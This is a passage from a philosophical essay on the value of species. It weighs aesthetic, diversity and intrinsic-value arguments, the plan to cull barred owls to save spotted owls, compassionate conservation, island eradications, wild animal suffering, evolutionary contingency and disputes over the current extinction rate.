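Sober also relied on aesthetic value, for a different reason. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his 1986 essay, he rejected the usual arguments for preserving species but did not think environmentalists needed a radically new ethics. Aesthetic value fit this view because people already value paintings and buildings without supposing they have feelings.

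An obvious difficulty with valuing species for their beauty is that many are not beautiful. Hettinger's *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation* sets out the objection that we shouldn't choose which animals to protect by how attractive they are, just as we shouldn't choose which people to protect that way. Critics already accuse US officials of favouring large, attractive animals over "creepy crawlies" when they apply the Endangered Species Act.

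One reply uses a broader idea of beauty. Hettinger counts an animal's behaviour and its context as well as its looks, so someone who learns how the humpback chub lives might come to find it beautiful. But if the chub is beautiful because it is well adapted, the argument rests mostly on its adaptations and is close to Cline's. The philosopher Emily Brady accepts that some things in nature are ugly and argues that people have good reason to protect and appreciate them anyway. According to the Blog of the APA's *Nature's Beauty Is Historical* (2023), one of her examples is the skunk's spray, which evolved to be repulsive.

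Attfield, replying to Sober, does not dismiss the value of beauty, but he thinks Sober overlooked the argument from the interests of future people, which also belongs to traditional ethics. This argument covers ugly species as well as beautiful ones, because even a plain fish may be useful or interesting to someone. But it brings back the problem that a small chance of benefit may not justify the cost.

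### Is variety good in itself?

Arne Næss thought that the richness and diversity of life forms were valuable in themselves. On this view, the rare mice matter because the world would be less varied without them, and no one has to show that a species has interests.

Variety can't improve everything, though. Suppose two hospitals have equally many patients who are suffering equally, but those in the first all have the same disease and those in the second have forty different ones. Nobody would think the second hospital better because of its variety. If variety is good, it must be because the varied things are already good in some way. Many people do think that ten different good paintings are better than ten copies of one, but galleries exist for visitors, who would get bored with the copies. To find out whether variety is good apart from its effect on visitors, we would have to imagine galleries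 that nobody will ever visit, as in Moore's example of the two worlds, and Moore himself came to distrust his judgement about those worlds.

Philosophers who defend the value of variety usually combine it with another value, as Næss and, more recently, Gregory Mikkelson do with harmony. Morrow (2023) makes a more limited claim in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*. She distinguishes a weak kind of intrinsic value from stronger kinds that involve moral standing or a strongly objective view of value. She argues that biodiversity probably lacks the stronger kinds but plausibly has the weak kind, so environmentalists should presume that it is valuable for its own sake.

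A little arithmetic shows how variety could explain the choice between the islands. Suppose that a species with *n* members adds √*n* to the value of the world, so that each extra member adds a little less than the one before. If there are a million house mice in the world, the loss of a hundred costs

√1,000,000 − √999,900 ≈ 0.05.

The loss of all hundred rare mice costs

√100 = 10.

The rare mice therefore matter two hundred times as much. If each extra member added the same value instead, the two losses would be equal, as the sentientist says.

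I chose the square root only for illustration, and nothing in nature shows that it is the right curve. But the example shows that someone can give priority to the last members of a kind without thinking of the kind as a victim. Variety can't be all that matters, though, because the millionth mouse feels as much pain in a trap as the first. A person who cares about both pain and variety has to count them in different ways and then decide how to combine them.

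### Newman's rainforest

The ecologist Jonathan Newman, a co-author of *Defending Biodiversity*, thinks this last step causes serious problems. His preprint *No, ecosystems do not have intrinsic value!* responds to the Conguillío Statement, in which 33 ecologists urged their colleagues to consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems. He posted it in January 2025 and has since revised it more than once.

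In the latest version, *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, Newman accepts that ecosystems have intrinsic value in the modest sense that people value them for their own sake. He objects to the stronger claim that their value creates duties for everyone, including people who don't care about them, and considers two ways to defend it.

One approach is to show that ecosystems matter for the same reasons as human beings. Philosophers have suggested various features that make human beings matter, such as autonomy, sentience, interests and the capacity to flourish. Newman argues that an ecosystem has none of them. A forest can work well, for instance by recovering quickly from a storm, or it can work badly. But a forest that works badly is not worse off, because it is not a subject whose life can go badly. The Conguillío Statement suggests otherwise when it says that ecosystems need space and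 resources to "thrive".

An earlier version, *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, applies the same reasoning to species. It seems right that a species has no feelings or plans. Its claim that a species can't flourish is more doubtful, because biocentrists think a plant can flourish without being a subject of experience, and anyone who accepts that has to explain why a species can't.

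The other defence is pluralism, the view that there is more than one basic source of value. People might matter because they have interests, and forests because of their integrity. To test this, Newman imagines a tropical rainforest that a government strictly protects for the forest's own sake. The managers prohibit clearing, hunting and gathering, but an Indigenous community has lived there for generations, and its food, culture and identity depend on the forest. If the forest and the people both have intrinsic value, it may be wrong to damage the forest and also wrong to stop the people from living as they do, so knowing that both have intrinsic value doesn't tell the managers what to do.

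Newman thinks that the forest's value makes little practical difference if pluralists always put human interests first, and that if they sometimes put the forest first, they need to say which human interests it can override and why.

Even if human interests always came first, a forest's own value would still matter whenever those interests were not at stake. A government choosing between two equally good routes for a road would have a reason to avoid the forest, and the last man on Earth would have a reason to leave it standing.

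### Do human values have the same problem?

The second half raises a fair question, but it applies beyond forests. Suppose two Indigenous communities need the same valley, which can support only one. Every person in both communities has intrinsic value for the same reason, but that doesn't determine which community should have the valley. So values can conflict without a ranking even when they all have the same source.

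Conflicts between human values are just as familiar. A health officer may have to weigh the freedom of someone with an infectious disease against other people's health when deciding whether to confine them, and no formula sets how many days of freedom are worth one case of illness. Few people conclude that freedom has no value of its own, or that health is all that matters. If the lack of a ranking showed that forests have no intrinsic value, it would show the same about freedom. Westeren, in a thesis on climate policy, defends the widely held view that some things have irreplaceable value, and looks for ways policy can take account of several human-centred values at once.

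Newman seems to have moved towards this view. In the 2025 abstract he says that pluralism won't work unless we are prepared to throw out our human ethics. In the longer revision he calls a plurality of values "neither unusual nor implausible" and makes the weaker but much better claim that pluralists owe an account of how to weigh them.

Weighing a forest against people may still be harder than weighing people against one another. The two communities can negotiate, share the valley or accept compensation, while a forest cannot and depends on people to speak for it. Someone might also argue that freedom and health both matter because they make human lives go better, which gives the health officer a rough common measure. The integrity of a forest and the survival of a culture have no obvious common measure. Woodhouse (2026), in *Conceptualizing Irreconcilable Disagreements in the Nature Futures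 Framework*, examines a planning tool that places intrinsic, instrumental and relational values at the corners of a triangle and explicitly trades them off. As the title suggests, some disagreements may have no point in the triangle that everyone could accept.

But people can often judge particular cases without a common measure. Destroying the whole rainforest to build a golf course would be wrong if the forest has any serious value of its own. Letting a child die to avoid picking a medicinal plant would also be wrong. The difficult cases lie in between, and in Newman's example it matters how much damage the community does. If the forest has kept its species through generations of hunting and small-scale clearing, a total ban would deprive the people of a great deal while protecting rather little.

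The rescuer with the boat has an easier decision. The mice on both islands have equal interests, so if the survival of a species has any value at all, that is enough to favour saving the rare ones. If there were a thousand house mice on the other island, she would need to know much more about how large that value is.

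## What if saving a species means killing animals?

The rescuer in the boat only had to leave some mice behind, but conservationists sometimes have to kill animals. They have poisoned rats on hundreds of islands so that native animals could recover, and the US government plans to shoot one species of owl in Pacific coast forests to save another.

### Barred owls and spotted owls

The northern spotted owl lives in old forests from British Columbia to northern California. The US government listed it as threatened in 1990, mainly because loggers had cut down so much of its habitat, and then restricted logging on federal land. The owl kept declining, and a major reason is the barred owl, a close relative from eastern North America that spread west during the twentieth century. Barred owls eat a wider range of prey than spotted owls, so many more of them can live in the same forest. They are also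 larger and more aggressive, and they drive spotted owls off their territories.

David Wiens of the US Geological Survey and his colleagues tested whether shooting barred owls helps spotted owls. They removed about 2,500 barred owls from parts of five study areas in Washington, Oregon and California, and left them alone in comparable places nearby. Spotted owl numbers fell by 0.2% a year where they removed barred owls and by 12.1% a year where they didn't. At those rates, a hundred spotted owls would become 98 after ten years with removal and 28 without it.

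In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls in the three states over thirty years. That is around 15,000 a year, or less than half of one per cent of North America's barred owls. Trained shooters play recorded calls to attract an owl and then shoot it with a shotgun. Where guns are unsuitable, they catch the owl and euthanise it. The plan doesn't allow public hunting, and it would leave barred owls in more than half of the spotted owl's range.

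The main opponents are the animal welfare groups Animal Wellness Action and the Center for a Humane Economy. They argue that barred owls from areas without shooting will keep replacing those killed, that shooters may confuse the two species in the dark, and that the killing could cost $1.35 billion, an estimate based on a grant that worked out at about $3,000 an owl. They also describe the barred owl's spread as natural. Many biologists think people made it possible by planting trees and suppressing fires on the Great Plains, which had been a barrier to forest birds, but this is hard to prove.

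Opponents challenged the plan in federal courts in Washington and Oregon. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled three grants for owl work in California, worth more than $1.1 million. That autumn John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried to overturn the plan through Congress. Timber companies, which had spent decades fighting protection for the spotted owl, wanted to keep the plan because it could make logging federal land easier. The Senate rejected Kennedy's resolution by 72 votes to 25 on 29 October 2025. Between 2009 and the vote, researchers had killed about 4,500 barred owls, or 1% of the number the plan allows.

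### What the three views imply for the owls

A sentientist has no reason to prefer an owl because its kind is rare. A barred owl presumably minds being shot as much as a spotted owl minds being driven out and starving. Since a forest supports more barred owls than spotted owls, the plan kills several barred owls for each spotted owl territory it frees, and the shooters have to keep killing newcomers. A sentientist will therefore probably oppose the plan, though she could support it if the shooting is nearly painless and displaced spotted owls die slowly. Her verdict also depends on the prey, because a barred owl eats many small animals, some of which can probably feel.

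A biocentrist like Taylor would also oppose the plan, but his objection wouldn't depend on how much the owls suffer. He thought that each owl has the same worth and that people should generally leave wild creatures alone. He also thought that people owe compensation for the harm they do, so loggers or their customers may owe something to spotted owls. But the barred owls did nothing wrong, and it would be odd to kill them as compensation. A biocentrist would want to know whether anything else would help, such as letting more forest grow old.

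An ecocentrist has the strongest reason to support the plan, and her verdict depends on the most facts. The shooting has to work over a whole region for decades, whereas the experiment covered a few areas for a few years. She also needs to know what would be lost with the northern spotted owl. It is one of three subspecies, and the other two live in California, the American Southwest and Mexico, though barred owls are now moving into California too. If barred owls did the same things in the forest as spotted owls, losing one subspecies might not make the forest less stable. But barred owls hunt more kinds of prey, so they may change the forest in other ways. Rolston's duty to species covers only extinctions that people cause, so her verdict also depends on whether people's changes to the Great Plains let barred owls spread west.

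### Callicott against animal liberation

Philosophers were arguing about cases like this long before the owl plan. In his 1980 essay *Animal Liberation* (not Singer's book of the same name), Callicott argued that the debate about animals had three sides. Some people thought only humans matter, others thought all sentient animals do, and supporters of Leopold's land ethic disagreed with both.

Under the land ethic, as Callicott then understood it, the good of the whole community of living things determines what is right. Killing a white-tailed deer may be a duty where deer are destroying the vegetation, while a lynx deserves special care because it is rare. Some bacteria may deserve more respect than dogs because they do more for the economy of nature. Callicott thought an individual deer becomes less precious as deer become more numerous, and he applied the same reasoning to people, suggesting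 there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears.

The philosopher Tom Regan, who thought that individual animals have rights, called this sort of view "environmental fascism". The label is harsh, but his objection is sound. If an individual's worth depends entirely on its contribution to the whole, nothing protects a person whom the whole could do without. Anyone who accepts Callicott's argument for shooting deer needs another principle to explain why it doesn't extend to people.

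Callicott came to agree that he had gone too far. He later proposed that people belong to several communities at once, including families, nations, a "mixed" community of humans and domestic animals, and the community of wild nature. Each brings its own duties, and joining a larger community doesn't cancel the duties of a smaller one. This protects human beings, but it doesn't settle what to do when the duties conflict.

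### Jamieson's reply

Jamieson (1997), in *Animal Liberation Is an Environmental Ethic*, denied that animal liberationists and environmentalists had ever been deeply divided. Both oppose people who poison rivers or clear rainforest for cattle, and wild animals need somewhere to live. He also distinguished primary from derivative value. Sentient beings have primary value because their lives can go better or worse from their own point of view. Rivers, forests and species have derivative value, which depends on how they fit into the lives of sentient beings.

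Derivative value can still be very great. Jamieson gives the example of Churchill, who moved works of art out of London during the Second World War using resources that could have saved lives. Jamieson thinks this may have been right. He also thinks a sentientist can value a desert or a wild river for its own sake, as people value paintings.

This is a good reply to the claim that sentientists can't care about species for their own sake, but it helps less with the question of whether to shoot barred owls. Churchill diverted resources from saving lives, but nobody would think it right to shoot Londoners to make room for the paintings in a shelter. Jamieson admits that he hasn't resolved the cases in which environmentalists want to kill common animals to save a rare plant. He notes that Gary Varner, who writes as an animal liberationist, accepts hunting that protects the welfare of the hunted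 population or the integrity of its ecosystem. Shooting deer that would otherwise starve meets the first condition. Barred owls are thriving, so only the second could justify shooting them.

Callicott (1998), in *'Back Together Again' Again*, welcomed Jamieson's approach but asked how to decide when derivative value should outweigh primary value, a question much like the one Newman put to pluralists. He also pointed out that different animals need different things. Deer thrive on the young shoots that grow after loggers clear a forest, while spotted owls need the old trees, so a forester can't decide what to do from concern for animals in general alone.

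Callicott now had two rules for conflicts. Duties to closer and older communities come first, unless the more distant duty protects a stronger interest. He applied these rules to the earlier dispute over logging in spotted owl habitat. The first rule favours the loggers because they belong to our human community. The second reverses the result because the owl stood to lose its existence, while the loggers stood to lose jobs, for which the government could compensate them. If saving the forest had meant killing loggers, he wrote, duties to the loggers would have come first.

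Callicott's two rules are harder to apply to the barred owl. The first doesn't help because neither owl shares a closer community with us than the other does. The second compares interests, but both sides have vital interests at stake, since barred owls would be killed and spotted owls could die out. Callicott would presumably favour the spotted owl, since his ethics still gives weight to wild communities as wholes, but his two rules don't settle how many barred owls could be killed to save it.

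### Compassionate conservation

Some conservationists think that deliberately killing sentient animals is the wrong way to protect nature. They call their approach compassionate conservation, and its mottos include "first, do no harm" and "individuals matter". In *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*, Wallach, Batavia and colleagues (2020) argue that sentient animals are persons, meaning that people owe them respect and shouldn't treat them merely as means to an end. In their view, a conservationist should treat an animal as she would wish to be treated in its place.

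The usual argument for killing animals in conservation is that it can be necessary to protect biodiversity and so can be right. Wallach and colleagues point out that this argument needs the moral premise that whatever is necessary for the goal is acceptable. Conservationists don't believe this in general, because they would never kill people to save a species, however much damage those people did. The premise must therefore apply only to non-human animals, and it needs a defence.

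Their own argument has a similar gap. They reason that because conservation aims to protect biodiversity, and biodiversity includes all life, conservation aims to protect all life. But protecting variety is a different aim from protecting each living thing, and the two can conflict, as they do with the barred owl.

Griffin, Callen and colleagues (2020) object in *Compassionate Conservation Clashes With Conservation Biology* that feelings are a poor guide, citing psychological research on empathy. People give more to one identified victim than to a group, and saving 80% of a hundred lives moves them more than saving 20% of a thousand, although the second saves 120 more people. Compassion for a trapped animal may likewise crowd out concern for thousands of unseen animals. The warning is fair, but Wallach and colleagues treat compassion as a settled trait of character, and the rule against harming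 doesn't depend on how anyone feels. Bias also influences which species conservationists want to kill other animals to save, and spotted owls are better known than most species.

A better objection is that refusing to kill can be bad for animals themselves. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, mice that arrived on ships eat albatross chicks alive, sometimes over several days. In *Consequences Matter* (2019), a group of conservationists accept a duty to minimise harm and avoid killing where they can, but argue that a rule of doing no harm doesn't always serve the welfare of individual animals. In *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* (2020), a welfare scientist sympathetic to the movement similarly fears that a well-meant decision not to act could have dire consequences.

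Defenders can answer that people are more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to prevent. Most of us believe something like this about human beings, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for five. This answer is less persuasive when people brought the mice to the island.

Other critics doubt that the movement is distinctive. *Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice* (2022) argues that the movement's philosophy does not rule out every harmful measure, so its supporters may make the same decisions as other conservationists. That may be true of some supporters, but anyone who takes Wallach and colleagues at their word could hardly accept a thirty-year programme of shooting owls.

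### What killing achieved on islands

The best evidence that killing can save species comes from islands, where rats, cats and goats brought by people have wiped out many native animals. In *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016) searched the literature and interviewed experts to find out what happened to native animals after 251 successful eradications of such mammals on 181 islands.

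Researchers reviewing the removal of invasive mammals from islands found benefits for 236 native species and lasting harm to seven. More than two-thirds of the species that benefited were birds. Some species recovered where they were, others returned by themselves, and conservationists brought back many more. Four threatened species, including the island fox of California and the Seychelles magpie-robin, improved enough to move to a lower category of extinction risk. On Anacapa Island, off California, the hatching success of Scripps's murrelet, a small seabird, tripled after black rats were removed.

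The poison used against rats on Hawadax Island in Alaska also killed 320 glaucous-winged gulls, which ate either the poison or poisoned rats. Within about a year, counts of gulls and their nests were at least ten times as high as before. For an ecocentrist, this recovery is enough to justify the gull deaths. A sentientist would still weigh the 320 deaths against the lives of the many gulls that hatched later.

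The count by Jones and colleagues may miss both benefits and harms, because few studies measured how much a population had grown and conservationists often don't monitor an island after an eradication. It also covers species and populations, so it can't show whether animals on the whole were better off. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* describes a more recent case in Brazil, where a native lizard and a threatened seabird increased quickly after the rats had gone, while land crabs showed no response.

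*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates on 998 islands. Excluding islands that the animals later reinvaded, 88% of the completed attempts succeeded. Poison was the main method in 95% of successful rat eradications. The usual poisons stop the blood from clotting, so the rats bleed internally and die over several days. Even a sentientist who accepts the aim has good reason to ask for a quicker poison.

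She may find killing rats on islands easier to accept than shooting barred owls. If an eradication succeeds, the killing stops and rats eat no more eggs or chicks. Barred owls can fly back into a forest, so people may have to keep shooting them for as long as they want spotted owls to survive. The islands show that killing can work where the sea keeps newcomers out, but they give less support to the owl plan.

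### Would fewer wild animals be better?

Sentientists who count the rats' deaths also have to consider what the rats' lives were like, and some of them think that most wild animals have lives not worth living. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, set out the main argument, following the philosopher Kyle Johannsen:

1. A life full of suffering that ends soon after birth may not be worth living.
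2. Most animals of species that produce very many young have lives like that.
3. Most sentient animals belong to such species.
4. So most sentient animals may have lives not worth living.

A female cod can produce two million eggs, and if the population is stable, only about two of the young reach adulthood. If most of the others hatch and die in pain, the sea seems to contain far more misery than happiness.

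Some people conclude that the world would be better with fewer wild animals. Browning and Veit note that this reasoning has been called the "logic of the logger" because it seems to make cutting down a forest a kindness. It divides sentientists and ecocentrists much more sharply than the owl case does. If it is right, a sentientist should regret the murrelets' recovery too, unless their lives are better than the rats'.

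Browning and Veit think the argument relies too heavily on people's intuitions about animals' lives. Predators often kill quickly, and the shock of an attack may dull the pain. Young animals may also enjoy feeding, exploring and resting before they die. Some may feel very little, because their nervous systems have barely developed. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered a model that seemed to prove suffering must outweigh enjoyment in nature, but he and Zach Groff later found mathematical errors in it. In the corrected model, either can outweigh the other.

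The number of animals also doesn't settle how much suffering there is, because the survivors live so much longer. Browning and Veit use the cod as an example. Suppose that a tenth of the eggs hatch, that each young fish feels a tenth as much as an adult, and that it suffers for ten seconds at an intensity of 100. The total is

2,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

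At an intensity of 100, that comes to about 230 units. Now suppose that the two survivors each live for sixteen years, or 5,840 days, and that their lives are just barely pleasant, at 0.1 on the same scale. Their total is

2 × 5,840 × 0.1 = 1,168 units.

In this example, happiness outweighs suffering by about five to one. (Browning and Veit put it at more than eight to one, but their figures don't give that result.) But if each young fish suffered for a minute instead of ten seconds, suffering would outweigh happiness. Nobody knows which duration is closer to the truth, or whether the adult's life is pleasant. The example shows that large numbers of early deaths don't prove the pessimist's case, but it doesn't prove the optimist's case either. Some philosophers also deny that one fish's pleasure can make up for another's pain.

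This uncertainty is a strong reason not to destroy habitats for the animals' sake. Doing so could irreversibly wipe out millions of good lives. Clearing land might also favour species with many short-lived young, which would increase the suffering it was supposed to reduce. Even Johannsen, who thinks people have a duty to intervene, rejects this approach. According to *Wild Animal Ethics*, Mullineaux's (2023) review of his book, Johannsen would prefer to edit wild animals' genes so that they eat differently and have fewer young. It is hard to imagine anyone doing that safely with present knowledge.

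A sentientist can also avoid the logger's conclusion by denying that people must produce as much happiness as possible. MacClellan (2012), in *Minding Nature*, argues that sentientists may value wild animals' freedom as well as their pleasure, or hold that our duties to animals are limited from the start. Someone who thinks animals have a right not to be killed, for instance, needn't think they have a right to be rescued from every predator.

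Animals' suffering still seems bad, whether or not it outweighs their pleasure. Browning and Veit think it is better to reduce the causes of suffering than the number of animals, provided that people first learn enough about the animals' lives. People have already reduced some causes of suffering, usually for their own benefit. Western European governments scattered vaccine baits to rid foxes of rabies, mainly to protect people and livestock. The vaccine also spared a great many foxes a horrible death. Fox numbers then rose, so foxes presumably killed more voles.

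## Does the accidental course of evolution bear on which species should exist?

The barred owl and the spotted owl became two species because populations of a common ancestor lived apart for a very long time. If those populations had stayed together, they might be one species today, and nobody would have to choose between barred and spotted owls. Every species depends in this way on particular past events that could have gone differently. This dependence is called evolutionary contingency.

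Some people conclude that species don't matter much because they are only accidents, while others think they matter more because the same accident won't happen twice. Both sides assume that evolution is largely accidental, which biologists dispute.

### Replaying the tape of life

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made contingency famous in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again from some early point. He thought it would turn out differently each time, and that humans would almost certainly not appear. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a deposit in the Canadian Rockies that preserves soft-bodied sea animals about half a billion years old. Many had body plans that later vanished, and Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better designed than the animals that died out. One of the fossils,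 a small swimmer called *Pikaia*, looked like an early relative of the vertebrates. If its kind had died out too, he argued, there would be no fish, birds or people.

The philosopher John Beatty pointed out in 2006 that Gould used "contingency" in two senses. Sometimes Gould meant that evolution is unpredictable, so it could turn out differently even from exactly the same starting point. At other times he meant that changing an early event would change later ones. A process can be contingent in one sense but not the other. For example, whether the last domino in a row falls depends on every domino before it, but is predictable. A coin toss is unpredictable but doesn't depend on the previous toss.

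The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose work on the Burgess Shale Gould had relied on, came to the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected examples of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes that work like cameras, though their last common ancestor had nothing so elaborate. The thylacine, a Tasmanian marsupial, looked much like a wolf. Conway Morris thought that there are only a few good ways for an organism to survive and that lineages repeatedly evolve toward them. He concluded that something like a human being was almost bound to appear.

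Convergence shows that some features are likely to evolve whatever path evolution takes, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular species would evolve. Hooked seeds or fruits have evolved in several plant families, including those of cleavers and agrimony, so if evolution started over, some plants would probably stick to fur. The beggar's-tick, however, would be very unlikely to evolve again. Similarly, in New Zealand, where bats were the only native land mammals, large birds called moa browsed the forests as deer do elsewhere.

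Richard Lenski, an American biologist, has come closest to replaying the tape. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors. Every day his laboratory moved one per cent of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose. All twelve evolved to grow faster on glucose, which fits Conway Morris's view. The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* can't normally eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to eat the citrate, but the other eleven did not.

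Lenski's colleague Zachary Blount restarted that population from samples the laboratory had frozen at different points in its past. Blount, Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that bacteria from generation 20,000 or later occasionally re-evolved the ability to eat citrate, but bacteria from earlier samples never did. Some earlier change had apparently made this possible. Both of Beatty's senses apply, since the outcome depended on that earlier change and most of the later samples still failed to repeat it. However, in 2016 researchers at the University of Idaho produced citrate-eaters within about a hundred generations by keeping the bacteria longer with citrate as their main food. How accidental an outcome is therefore depends partly on the environment.

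### Pyron's essay

Alexander Pyron, the biologist who said that conservation relieves our guilt, based much of his case on evolutionary history. The Washington Post's *We don't need to save endangered species. Extinction is part of evolution* (2017) opens in Ecuador, where he found a small toad that biologists had thought extinct. He and his colleagues sent several to a captive breeding centre. He wrote that the toads will die out one day anyway and that "the world will be none the poorer for it", because dozens or hundreds of new species will replace them.

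The Independent reprinted Pyron's essay as *Species die. Get over it* (2017). Nearly 2,900 scientists and supporters signed a protest letter by Alexandre Antonelli and Allison Perrigo of Gothenburg University, according to Dawn Bazely Lab's *Countering a Science Communications Failure*, and the Post printed a short version on 15 December.

Pyron then took back part of what he had written. In *Biologist argues that we don't need to save endangered species* (Why Evolution Is True, 2017), the biologist Jerry Coyne quotes Pyron's admission that he had "succumbed to a temptation to sensationalize" parts of his argument. Pyron also disowned the Post's headlines, which included the claim that we should worry about biodiversity only when it helps us. *Is mass extinction unimportant?* (Proyect, 2017) quotes him as saying, "I did not write these words, I do not believe these things". But his essay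 says that conservation is "for ourselves and only ourselves", which is very close to the claim he disowned. Coyne thought the headlines summarised the essay accurately.

Whatever Pyron now believes, many people share the thoughts in his essay. They are easier to judge if we separate four arguments that start from evolutionary history:

- Extinction is natural, so people do nothing wrong by causing it.
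- Species exist by accident, so none of them deserves to exist.
- Evolution's accidents can't be repeated, so every lineage is irreplaceable.
- Life recovers over millions of years, so present losses hardly matter.

Pyron uses the arguments from naturalness and recovery. The argument from irreplaceability favours conservation.

### If extinction is natural, can it be wrong to cause it?

Pyron compares people to beavers. A beaver's dam wipes out river species in one place and makes a lake where others can live. People are part of the biosphere too, he says, so the consequences of what they do are "just as natural".

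This depends on what "natural" means. If it covers everything that living things do, people included, then poisoning a river is natural, but so is poisoning a neighbour, and the word can't show that either is permissible. If "natural" means happening without human action, then extinctions that people cause aren't natural. Beavers also can't consider whether to build somewhere else, and people can. (Even with a clear meaning of "natural", the argument would still have to cross the gap between "is" and "ought".)

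Pyron doesn't apply the principle consistently. He thinks climate change creates a moral duty to act because it could produce a billion refugees and widespread famine. Human action would cause these harms just as it would cause the loss of a toad. He treats the two cases differently because only the famine hurts people, so his argument rests on anthropocentrism, and the claim that extinction is natural adds nothing to it.

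He also points out that 99.9% of all the species that ever lived are extinct. This makes it certain that the beggar's-tick will disappear eventually, but that doesn't justify wiping it out, just as the certainty of death doesn't justify murder.

Rolston defends species by arguing that natural extinction differs from human-caused extinction about as much as death from natural causes differs from murder. In nature, a species dies out when it no longer fits its habitat, and other species take its place, some of them its own descendants. When people destroy a habitat quickly, he writes, the lineage ends without descendants. Rolston concludes that people have a duty to avoid causing extinctions but no duty to species to prevent natural ones, although they might owe it to other people to save a useful plant from natural extinction.

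In *On the Nature of Species and the Moral Significance of their Extinction* (2012), the philosopher Russell Powell warns that common-sense intuitions about extinction are untrustworthy and questions whether human-caused extinction is morally unique. Those on his side of the debate consider extinctions about equally bad whether or not people cause them.

Rolston and Powell are partly talking about different things. Being killed by lightning can be as bad for the victim as being murdered, but only the murder is wrong. Likewise, people can be at fault for causing an extinction without the loss being any greater than if it had happened naturally.

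This creates a problem for Rolston, though, because people usually try to prevent bad things that are nobody's fault, as doctors do when they treat natural diseases. Suppose a volcano is about to bury the only hillside where a certain snail lives, and moving fifty snails would take an afternoon. If the species has the value Rolston sees in it, it is hard to believe that we have no reason to move the snails for its sake, when we would have a strong reason if a mining company were about to bury the hillside.

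Rolston could reply that he values the process by which species replace one another more than any one species, and that natural extinction is part of that process. But the volcano would leave the snail with no descendants, just as the mine would. People also sometimes start new lineages. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues note in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* that plants and animals that people have moved around the world may evolve into new species, although biologists dispute how much this could offset the losses. The difference between nature and people is therefore in the overall balance of species gained and lost. Rolston is right that over the long run nature has produced species faster than it has destroyed them. Whether people have upset that balance depends on how fast species are now dying out.

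### The rate of extinction

Biologists usually measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years. At a rate of one, a million species would lose one each year. For plants, *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives a natural background rate of 0.05 to 0.35 and a present rate of 18 to 26, roughly 50 to 500 times as high.

A similar sum is possible with the records of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the best-known list of threatened species. By 2024 it had assessed 163,022 species, and 989 of those it listed had died out since 1500. That comes to

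989 ÷ (163,022 × 500 years) ≈ 12 per million species-years.

But 500 years is very short compared with the periods that fossils cover, which makes the rates hard to compare. Extinctions often come in bursts. Fossils usually can't be dated precisely enough to pick out a burst, so its rate is averaged with the quiet periods around it. Hatfield and colleagues report that geologists may have underestimated the rate of the late Triassic extinction a hundredfold, if it lasted 50,000 years instead of seven million. This is one reason estimates vary so widely. *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction* (2026) puts the current rate at anything from 20 to 8,343 times the background rate.

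In 2025 biologists argued publicly about whether the current loss of species amounts to a sixth mass extinction. A mass extinction is usually defined as the loss of at least 75% of species within two million years. This has happened about five times, most recently when an asteroid struck 66 million years ago. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, had argued that another has probably begun, partly because official lists neglect invertebrates. They extrapolated from land snails to estimate that between 7.5% and 13% of known species have died out since 1500. In 2023 Paul Ehrlich and the ecologist Gerardo Ceballos claimed that genera, or groups of closely related species, were disappearing ever faster, and that this threatened human civilisation.

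The evolutionary biologists John Wiens and Kristen Saban disagreed with both. Cowie and colleagues replied that denying the danger makes a mass extinction more likely, and Wiens and Saban answered with *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported* (2025). A month later, they reported in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025) that 102 of the 22,760 genera with at least one assessed species, or 0.45%, were extinct. About three-quarters of the extinct genera had lived only on islands, and the rate of loss had peaked around 1900. In Science News's *A sixth mass extinction?*, Ceballos called the disagreement largely semantic. Ehrlich thought that counting extinct species was beside the point if most insect populations were collapsing. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that ecosystems are still declining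 even as extinctions slow.

Much of the dispute comes from measuring different things. Wiens and Saban measure how many species have already gone extinct. Popular Science's *Are we in a sixth mass extinction?* puts confirmed extinctions over 500 years at about 0.1% of known species, far below 75%. Their opponents measure how fast species are disappearing. *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction* calculates that, at current estimated rates, losses will reach 75% in between 2,604 and 34,808 years, which is as fast as some past mass extinctions. This projection assumes that the causes of extinction will stay the same, but Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups*, reports that they have changed from invasive species, which caused most of the losses on islands, to habitat loss, which is the main threat now.

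That is also why the slowdown gives little comfort. Wiens himself fears that climate change could destroy 30% or 40% of species within a century. Rolston wrote in 1995 that about a fifth might be lost within a few decades. Confirmed extinctions are far below that, though most species are unnamed and could disappear unnoticed. Hatfield and colleagues count losses from 130,000 years ago, when people were beginning to spread. They think these losses are far smaller than those the asteroid caused, but may already exceed almost any since the asteroid.

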